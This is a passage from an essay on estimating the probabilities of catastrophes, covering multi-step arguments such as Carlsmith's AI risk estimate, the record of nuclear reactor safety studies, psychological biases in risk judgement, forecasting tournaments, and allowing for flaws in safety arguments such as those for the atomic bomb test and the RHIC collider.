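Carlsmith tried to address the multiple-stage objection. He rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted this wasn't much of a test, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also warned that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen. He considered his total a lower limit because a catastrophe could occur even if some premises were false. But he also had a general sense that scenarios this specific usually turn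 out to be wrong.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith frames the problem as avoiding a catastrophe, when he could have asked what it would take to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. Reaching that state may also require several things to go right, and using those steps as the chain would make safety look improbable. The arithmetic doesn't determine which chain to use. Both give the same answer if the estimates are consistent, so working through both is an easy way to check them.

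Agreement between people who use the same six steps is some evidence about the individual steps, but it does little to show that these are the right steps. Rohin Shah reported in the *Alignment Newsletter* that he put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%.

### The record of nuclear reactors

Nuclear power is a better test because engineers estimated the chance of a meltdown early on, and the world has since run many reactors.

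Officials first estimated the probability of a reactor catastrophe largely from expert opinion. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a 1957 report from Brookhaven National Laboratory found that a reactor that lost its coolant, emergency cooling and containment could kill 3,400 people. After polling experts, the US Atomic Energy Commission put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). It admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude".

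In the 1970s the commission paid for a proper calculation, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of its own staff. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the work, reports that the project took three years and cost $3 million. Rasmussen's team used event trees, which start with a failure such as a broken cooling pipe and branch at each safety system depending on whether it works. To estimate how often a system fails, the engineers drew a fault tree, which traces the failure back to causes such as a stuck valve, a loss of power or an operator's mistake. They multiplied the probabilities along each branch, then added the results for the branches that ended in a melted core.

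In an invented example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that branch of the event tree has a probability of one in 100,000 per reactor-year. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study*, published in 1975 and often called the Rasmussen report, used trees with far more branches and put the total chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year.

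Critics attacked the study at once. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, challenged it in its 1977 review, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors*. The same year, the NRC asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead an outside review. According to the NRC, his committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". It also thought the report had greatly understated its margins of error. According to the NRC's history, the team had too little data, and the executive summary presented very low probabilities with more confidence than they deserved.

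Then came the accidents. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986, and three at Fukushima in Japan melted after the tsunami of 2011. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years altogether, roughly a quarter of them in the United States. How well the 1975 figure has done depends on what one counts:

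| What to count | Reactor-years, roughly | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core melts in US light-water reactors, the type in the study | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Accidents worldwide | 20,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Melted cores worldwide | 20,000 | 1 | 5 |

The American record fits the estimate fairly well. If the true rate was one in 20,000, there was about a 22% chance of seeing at least one meltdown by now. At that rate, the chance of three or more accidents worldwide was about 8%, and the chance of five or more melted cores was less than half a percent. The last figure assumes that each core melted independently, and at Fukushima they plainly didn't.

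Several of these counts are defensible. Rasmussen's team studied American light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, so it seems unfair to judge those reactors by Chernobyl, a very different Soviet design. A count that leaves out Chernobyl should also leave out the reactor-years of other designs the team didn't study. Some smaller or experimental reactors have also had partial melts, including Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966. And operators made many changes after Three Mile Island, so the later record partly reflects safer plants than the ones in the study.

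A 1981 paper in *Nuclear Technology*, titled *WASH-1400* after the Rasmussen report's official number, compared the report's core-melt estimate with the operating records of American commercial reactors, commercial reactors worldwide, and the worldwide group plus the US Navy's reactors. It concluded that the estimate couldn't be too low. Since Chernobyl and Fukushima, the estimate looks a few times too low when compared with either worldwide record.

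An estimate that is off by a factor of three to five is quite good for a kind of accident with so little history. But the Fukushima meltdowns show how dependence between failures can make this kind of calculation wrong. The earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. An analyst who treated those failures as unrelated would have multiplied two small probabilities and got a result that was too low, because one earthquake was enough to cause both. The tsunami also reached several reactors on the site, so their risks weren't independent either.

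The trees were probably more useful for finding weak points than for estimating the total probability. The Rasmussen report had drawn attention to small leaks as a more likely cause of meltdown than the huge pipe breaks regulators had focused on, and the accident at Three Mile Island began with coolant escaping through a valve that had stuck open.

This record is too short to test rates much below one in 20,000. If the rate were one in a million, today's number of reactors would have to run for about another two thousand years before we should expect one event.

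### Giving a claim "just 1%"

When there is no data on the steps, people sometimes choose a modest-looking probability and work out what it implies. The philosophers David Thorstad and Richard Yetter-Chappell disagree about whether this is legitimate.

Their example is the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay low. If that is true, surviving this century could secure an enormously long future, so reducing today's risk would be extraordinarily valuable. Chappell argues that the hypothesis can matter even to people who don't think it is probable. Suppose a person is 99% confident in a model on which some project saves a thousand lives, and 1% confident in a model on which it saves a billion. The expected number of lives saved is just over 10 million, nearly all of it from the model the person thinks is probably wrong.

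Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls this style of argument the "nontrivial probability gambit". He objects that its users assign a probability of 1% without offering significant new evidence. He says anyone can name high-stakes scenarios, and invents a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future has to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would give that a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most specific claims about the distant future must have very low probabilities, because each has countless mutually exclusive alternatives. At most a hundred of these could have a probability of 1% each.

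Thorstad then breaks the time of perils into its parts. The versions that give the future the most value require the risk to be high today, perhaps 10–20% this century, to fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then to stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. He doesn't think it obvious that these claims together deserve a probability of 1%, or even one in 100,000.

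Chappell replied in the comments on Thorstad's post that his numbers were only illustrations. He had been explaining how expected value works and arguing that an earlier paper by Thorstad was wrong to dismiss the hypothesis just because it was "probably false" and the arguments for it were "inconclusive." He also thought the carols scenario was far less credible than the time of perils.

Chappell is right that showing a claim is probably false doesn't show that it is too improbable to matter. But this arithmetic can't be used to derive the 1%, and "nowhere near as credible" is the judgement that needs defending. One could defend it by pointing out that people want to survive and will try to reduce the risk, whereas hardly anyone wants a future of compulsory carols. That is the beginning of a mechanism, which a critic could examine step by step.

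A claim's probability also depends on how precise it is. "Extinction risk will fall at some point" could easily deserve a probability above 1%, because it is true in many possible futures. Far fewer include a ten-thousandfold fall within three centuries that lasts for a billion years. An advocate who defends the loose claim but uses the stakes of the precise one has skipped most of the steps in the causal chain.

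Thorstad also warns about relying on small probabilities repeatedly in the same argument. An argument may depend on a small chance that the future population is vast, another that the risk will stay low, and another that a particular project can make a difference. If each claim has a 1% probability given the ones before it, the probability that all three are true is one in a million.

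## Correcting for the pull of vivid scenarios

When there are no past cases to count, the probabilities of the steps in a causal chain come from somebody's judgement. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the early 1970s and have found that people often overestimate the probability of a danger after hearing a detailed story about it, and underestimate it when nobody has described how the danger could happen.

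### Stories with a cause in them

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) describe an experiment they ran at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would suspend relations that year. The second group gave the higher estimate, although two events can't be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

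The same thing happened with other pairs of events, including one about a flood, which the researchers gave to 245 Canadian students. The figures are geometric means, which stop a few high answers from dominating the average.

| Event alone | Estimate | Event with a cause | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The superpowers suspend relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the superpowers suspend relations | 0.47% |
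| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 3.1% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and American consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

Tversky and Kahneman thought the causal link was responsible, and tested this by asking 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey. Of these students, 58% mistakenly thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the researchers asked a new group about two unrelated men, one with the heart attack and the other over 55, only 29% made the same mistake.

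A motive can have a similar effect. Students read about a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling, then ranked possible findings of a police investigation into him by likelihood. 23% thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. That share rose to 50% when the statement added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police.

Each cause added to a story about a catastrophe makes the story less probable but may also make it more convincing. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges a catastrophe's probability by its mechanism.

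There is a reasonable defence of the forecasters. Each saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves. A forecaster who hadn't thought of Poland might learn from the longer version that there was a plausible route to a diplomatic break, and so raise the estimate. On this reading the mistake was the 0.14%, which was too low because the first group had overlooked that route. The experiment doesn't show whether the story made one estimate too high or the oversight made the other too low.

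The defence doesn't work when the same person answers both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of the men in the health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. The second answer was higher for 65% of the students.

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people rank "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable for her than "bank teller". Cheng, Fong and colleagues repeated a version of this in a preregistered study of 1,032 people, and their results for Linda supported the original finding. This is good evidence that the fallacy is real, but less direct evidence about the Poland example, because people misjudge Linda by matching her to a stereotype, which doesn't involve a cause. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged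 that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't measure how often people make such errors in ordinary life.

### Things that are easy to remember or imagine

An older explanation for such errors is that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but people can think of words much more easily by their first letter, and 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. In another experiment, people listened to a list with 19 very famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. Afterwards, 80 of the 99 listeners wrongly thought the list had more names of the sex with the very famous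 names.

The letter result has held up. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that a 2016 project replicated it with about 2,900 participants. It is less certain that the feeling of ease is what misleads people. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) meta-analysed the large literature on this question. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate* (2021) argues that journals' preference for positive results could explain all 200 or so significant findings, and reports that the only replication registered in advance found no effect.

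Tversky and Kahneman ended their 1973 paper by discussing events so unusual that people have no examples to remember. They suggested that people then try to make up a story that leads to the event. If they can't think of one, they treat the event as impossible or nearly so. If one story is especially compelling, the event seems probable, and other stories become harder to think of. Tversky and Kahneman presented this as speculation and had no experiments to support it.

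Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested part of this idea before the 1976 election by asking 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good one were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better win–loss record. Asking students to explain the imagined event as well made no further difference.

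In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter tested the method in people's homes. Some householders heard about the benefits of cable television, and others imagined enjoying them. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second. The difference reflects how much people wanted cable as much as how strongly they expected to have it.

In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students were given familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others were given obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who only read about them. When the symptoms were obscure,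 trying to imagine the disease made catching it seem less likely. If this is right, asking a committee to picture a strange new catastrophe could lower its estimate of the probability.

Recent experiments give much less support to the idea that imagining a danger makes it seem more likely. In *A Terrible Future* (2019), Bø and Wolff had some of their 277 participants imagine sitting in a restaurant abroad and hearing explosions and gunfire. These people rated the risk of terrorism no higher than people who had thought about terrorism in general terms or hadn't been asked to think about it at all. In *I Can See Clearly Now* (2020), Bø and Wolff tried floods and extreme temperatures with 170 students and again found no effect. In *The effect of narratives on perceived antibacterial resistance susceptibility* (2026), Vonken, Candel and colleagues report that 237 Dutch medical students felt no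 more susceptible to resistant infections after reading or writing a story than after reading plain information.

These tests are weaker than they appear. Bø and Wolff asked how risky it would be *if* participants experienced more floods, which is mostly a question about how bad floods are. Both of their experiments were also too small to detect a modest effect reliably. By contrast, *Affect-Laden Imagery and Risk Taking* reports that imagining the bad consequences of a risk increased people's stress and made the risk seem greater. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* reports that a 2021 experiment improved people's judgements of pandemic risk by combining facts with imagined consequences.

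The conjunction fallacy has much firmer support than the claim that simply picturing an event makes it seem more likely. It would be a mistake to divide an estimate by a fixed amount because its scenario is vivid.

### Ignoring the odds

People can also react to how terrible an outcome is and pay little attention to its probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this "probability neglect". His main evidence came from an experiment that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

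| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People's answers followed the odds closely when money was at stake, but making the shock 99 times as likely raised the amount they would pay to avoid it by less than half. Sunstein found something similar when he asked law students what they would pay to remove a small cancer risk. When the risk was ten times larger, the amounts they gave were far less than ten times larger.

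In the same paper, Rottenstreich and Hsee reported that most people preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star, but preferred a 1% chance of the kiss to a 1% chance of the money. Many Labs 2, a large international project, repeated this experiment with several thousand people in the 2010s and didn't find the effect. This doesn't refute the shock result, but that result has less support than its fame suggests. The results may have little to do with fear. Peter McGraw and colleagues argued in 2010 that people have trouble putting a price on anything that isn't money, and so give similar answers whatever the odds.

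People probably can't remove feeling from these judgements, even if that were a good idea. *Affect Risk and Decision Making* argues that analytic thinking about risk is unlikely to be rational without some guidance from emotion. Someone who felt nothing about a nuclear attack might never bother to estimate its probability.

Governments can neglect probability deliberately. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind describes how American officials reacted in November 2001 to reports that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Suskind argues that this thinking came to guide much of American policy, including the invasion of Iraq.

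Suppose there is a 1% chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people, and some response would certainly prevent it. The expected loss without the response is 1,000 deaths, so someone comparing expected deaths would reject any response that killed more than 1,000 people. Someone who followed the rule and treated the attack as certain would accept a response that killed 99,000.

Sunstein criticised Cheney's doctrine in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) for ignoring the costs and dangers of the response. He makes the same complaint about strong precautionary rules. The doctrine can also contradict itself. If there was a 1% chance of a nuclear attack without a war, and a 1% chance that the war would provoke one, the doctrine would treat an attack as certain with or without the war.

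The doctrine's defenders have a point, because 1% is a very high probability for a nuclear attack. Ignoring the report would have been reckless, and any ordinary calculation would have justified spending a lot of money on an urgent investigation. The mistake was to treat a 1% chance as a certainty when choosing a response.

### Causes that nobody listed

All of these errors can make people worry too much, but one experiment suggests that people can also worry too little. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, the kind of diagram that engineers used to estimate the risk of a reactor meltdown. This one sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh called "all other problems". People estimated how many failures out of every 100 belonged to each branch.

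The researchers then removed three of the six main branches and gave the diagram to new groups. All the failures from the missing branches now belonged under "all other problems", but people hardly noticed:

| Branches removed | "All other problems" in the full tree | What it should have become | What people said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 8% | 47% | 14% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine faults | 8% | 61% | 23% |

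Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake, even though everyone knows that cars have batteries. Someone assessing a new technology is much less likely to notice that an important branch is missing.

Fischhoff and his colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when the diagram split it into two. Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler offered an explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A, when B is the alternative, is:

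P(A rather than B) = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

The important assumption is that an event usually gains support when somebody names its parts. If "a severe pandemic" has a support of 2 and "no severe pandemic" has 98, the judged probability of a severe pandemic is 2%. If the description then changes to "a severe natural pandemic or a severe engineered one" and each part has a support of 1.5, the total is 3 and the judged probability rises to about 3%, although the event is the same.

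Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about the causes of death in the United States. The students' average estimate for all natural causes was 58%. Their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

Support theory explains how a list of scenarios can exaggerate every item and still understate the total danger. People judge each named scenario against a remainder whose contents nobody has spelled out, so they give the remainder too little weight. In an invented example, a catastrophe could happen in ten ways, each with a probability of one in 10,000. An analyst describes three of them in detail and gives each a probability of two in 10,000. The other seven go under "other", which gets one in 10,000 when it should get seven. The analyst's total is seven in 10,000, while the true total is about ten. A critic could correctly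 object that all three estimates are too high, but correcting only those would lower the total to four in 10,000, even further from the true figure.

Naming the parts of a category can also lower an estimate of its probability. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues found that people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from "disease". These unusual causes of death seem to have distracted people from common ones. A list of bizarre disasters may therefore make a category of danger look less probable.

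People also underrate rare events when they learn the odds from experience. In a 2004 experiment by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read a description of the odds, 64% chose the certain loss. Other students had to learn the odds by pressing buttons and watching what came up, and only 28% of them chose the certain loss.

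Part of the reason is that they didn't press the buttons very often. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss. A later meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff and colleagues found the same difference between description and experience across many experiments, though it was considerably smaller on average.

The samples are far worse for real catastrophes. An official who works for 50 years has a 99.5% chance of never seeing a disaster that happens once in 10,000 years. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people managing flood plains worried about losses only up to the size of recent floods.

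People may overrate a rare danger because they have heard it described vividly, or underrate it because they have never lived through it. Both errors could be present when a worried specialist argues with a calm official, and neither person's confidence would show which error was larger.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 researchers set up something close to that argument. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months estimating the chances of various catastrophes. They worked through four stages, alone and in teams, and the organisers rewarded them for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The median estimates for the period up to 2100 were far apart:

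| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity goes extinct, from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| An engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The gap was widest for engineered pathogens, at a factor of 100. Months of discussion barely reduced the disagreement. The organisers tried again in 2023 with 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. Over eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

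The tournament wasn't designed to show which of several explanations accounts for the gap, and all of them could be true at once. Specialists might overrate a disaster because they spend their careers thinking about how it could happen, which would fit the experiments above. Superforecasters might underrate disasters without precedent because they made their names on questions about the next year or two, where "nothing dramatic happens" is usually a good answer. People who are already worried about a danger are also more likely to become specialists in it.

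By 2025 the organisers could check some of the shorter-term forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions out of 172 that had known answers. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, but they made different mistakes:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% probability | 8.6% probability |
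| Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024 | Expected $4.50 | Expected $3.50 |
| Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 | Expected 0.32 million | Expected 0.60 million |

In these three cases, the specialists expected more change than the superforecasters did. The specialists' forecasts were more accurate on AI, where change came fast, and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon removal, where it didn't. People who know how something could happen may tend to give it a higher probability, which would fit this pattern, but the pattern comes from only a handful of questions.

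Forecasters who thought extinction was likely did about as well on these questions as those who thought it was very unlikely. Individual forecasters also didn't beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions were about improbable events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Such a test favours anyone who expects little change, so it can't show whose estimate of an unprecedented catastrophe is better.

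How researchers ask the question may affect the answer more than anything said in the debate. The organisers also asked members of the public about the chance that AI would cause human extinction. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Another group, who saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X", gave a median below one in a million. These medians are so far apart that at least one group's numbers must have meant very little.

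### Corrections and the evidence for them

One tested correction is to estimate every part of a story separately before estimating the whole story. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about heart attacks in men over 55, they tried several ways of presenting the question:

| How the researchers asked | Students who made the conjunction error |
|---|---|
| Original question: the percentage with a heart attack, then the percentage over 55 with a heart attack | 65% |
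| Students also estimated the percentage over 55 before combining the two | 31% |
| Students estimated how many men out of 100, instead of a percentage | 25% |
| Both changes | 11% |

The original question already started with the general event, and most students still made the error. It helped when they estimated the other part as well. For a catastrophe, this means writing down the probability of a flood that kills a thousand people, then of the earthquake, and finally of both together. If the last number is higher than either of the others, the estimates need revising. The story may deserve less belief, or it may reveal a route to the flood that the estimator had missed, in which case the flood estimate should go up. It also seems sensible to think in counts, such as how many out of a million similar years would include the disaster. But the students were estimating something common and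 familiar, so the method may not work as well for probabilities of one in a million.

It also helps to write out the story in which the harm doesn't happen, in as much detail as the story in which it does. In 1980, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people were more realistic about how likely their answers to general knowledge questions were to be right after writing down a reason they might be wrong. Writing down a reason they might be right didn't help. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston found that telling students with strong opinions about the death penalty to be fair had little effect on how they judged new research. Asking them whether they would have judged it the same way if it had reached the opposite result made them noticeably less biased.

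A rival story, in which the plant avoids a meltdown, would include which backup pump starts, who notices the alarm, and how long they have to act. "The safety systems will probably work" is too vague to offset a step-by-step account of how they fail. The two writers should have similar amounts of time and knowledge, or the comparison will mostly reflect who writes better.

Adding a branch for "all other causes" is necessary but not enough, since every diagram in the car experiment had one and people still put far too little in it. It is better to base the branch's size on a record of past failures. An engineer could take a list of expected failures from twenty years ago and check what share of later accidents it missed. If it missed a third, then "other" should start at about a third of the total. Where there are no accidents to check, near misses may give a rough idea. People can also put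 too much in "other", as Jeff Kaufman found with the many "other" categories in his cryonics estimate.

Finally, several people can make estimates separately before discussing them. In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of many forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. An organiser could also copy the Istanbul design and give the detailed scenario to only half the estimators. The difference between the two halves would show how much the scenario affected people's estimates, but not which half was right, so the organiser would still have to ask whether the scenario had given people new information.

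Taking a median removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists gave them 24.6%. Both averages were too low, so combining the two groups' forecasts would still have given too low a probability.

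## Allowing for mistakes in the argument itself

When scientists calculate the chance of a catastrophe, they calculate how likely it is if their reasoning is right. The chance that their reasoning is wrong makes hardly any difference to a risk of 10%, but for a risk of one in a billion it can matter more than anything in the calculation. Forecasters who all rely on the same safety report will share any mistake in it.

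### From one in a billion to one in a million

Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the argument in the safety report is sound. Either the argument is sound or it isn't, so there are two separate cases in which X could happen. The probability of X in each case is the chance that the case holds, multiplied by the chance of X if it does. Adding the two gives the formula Ord and colleagues use:

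P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

The report supplies only P(X given A). In their example, this is one in a billion. A reader finds the argument very solid and gives it only one chance in 1,000 of containing a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, and puts that at one in 1,000 too:

(1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

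The result is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the report had been wrong.

Doubt about the argument raises a very low estimate, even though a flawed report could also have exaggerated the danger, because a probability of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion but can rise by far more. For the same reason, doubt would lower an extremely high estimate.

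Some evidence supports the figure of one in 1,000 for a serious flaw. Medical journals retract about six papers in every 100,000. One statistical study estimated that they would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, but many flawed papers are never retracted.

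Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument could be wrong. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the argument is wrong and the report's figure is correct would still estimate the risk at about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

### Theory, model and calculation

A safety argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. The theory is the general science, such as the laws of gravity. The model applies that science to a particular case, for example by deciding which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The calculations then produce the number. Since the argument needs all three:

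P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations are correct)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's theory of gravity isn't exactly right, but it can predict the paths of most asteroids.

Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats rock. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's software required metric ones.

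Ord and colleagues use the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 as their example of a failed model. The bomb's designers at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They were experts who understood the relevant physics and knew that mistakes could kill people, but their model left out reactions of the bomb's lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

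Simple mistakes are common even when lives are at stake. Hospital studies suggest that staff get the dose wrong 1–2% of the time, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. If an argument has 30 steps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%.

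### Igniting the atmosphere

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether an explosion could start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the air or the oceans and kill everyone. The physicist Adrian Kent describes their work in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, who wrote the Los Alamos study, concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen in the air to sustain such a reaction, and that a reaction consuming the whole atmosphere was less likely still. They didn't calculate a probability, but they mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way than they had analysed. They recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

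In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. She reported that Compton would have called off the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculations had put it slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time of the test, so a true risk of three in a million would have meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

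Kent couldn't see how any calculation had produced this figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, a senior physicist at Los Alamos during the war. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". As far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected the interview.

### Killer strangelets

In 1999 newspapers asked whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a machine at Brookhaven for smashing gold nuclei together, might destroy the Earth. The most discussed possibility involved strange matter. Ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks. Strange matter would also contain strange quarks, and some physicists had speculated that it could be more stable than ordinary matter. A small lump of it is called a strangelet. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, which are positively charged, and might absorb them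 until it had consumed the planet.

Kent lists five conditions for this to happen:

1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Strangelets can be stable while negatively charged.
3. The collider can produce negatively charged strangelets that last long enough to matter.
4. A strangelet survives the collisions that slow it down in the surrounding material.
5. It fuses with nuclei and stays negatively charged as it grows, so the process continues.

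Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing. Kent thinks the other two would be plausible if those three were true anyway.

Brookhaven asked four physicists to review the danger. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argue that strangelets small enough for a collider to make would probably be unstable, and that the most stable ones would almost certainly have a positive charge and so repel nuclei. They also cite evidence from cosmic rays, the fast particles that arrive from space. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times, at energies similar to those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. The new collider would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If such collisions easily made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would have turned into strange matter long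 ago.

The comparison isn't exact. The collider uses gold, which is much rarer than iron on the Moon and in cosmic rays. A cosmic ray would also send a strangelet through the Moon at high speed, which might break it up, whereas two beams meeting head-on could leave one almost at rest. The reviewers therefore calculated several upper bounds on the risk over ten years, using different assumptions about which natural collisions were similar enough to count:

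| Natural collisions that count | Bound in first version | Bound in revised version | Expected deaths at revised bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron hitting iron, at the older accelerator's energies | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Gold hitting iron, at the older accelerator's energies | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Iron hitting iron, at the new collider's energies | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

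If only gold hitting gold counts, the Moon provides no useful bound at all.

In their first version, the reviewers described the two weaker bounds as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they refined the calculation, dropped the phrase and declined to say what bound would be acceptable. They still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient on their own. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the unrevised version. The law professor Eric Johnson writes in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) that the laboratory later upgraded the collider and extended its programme without a new safety assessment.

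Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rujula and Ulrich Heinz used the observed rate of exploding stars to set a separate bound on the risk. If cosmic rays made strangelets in space, the strangelets would eventually be swept into new stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more explosions than they do. From this, they calculated that the risk of a quick catastrophe was below one in 50 million over the collider's ten years of operation.

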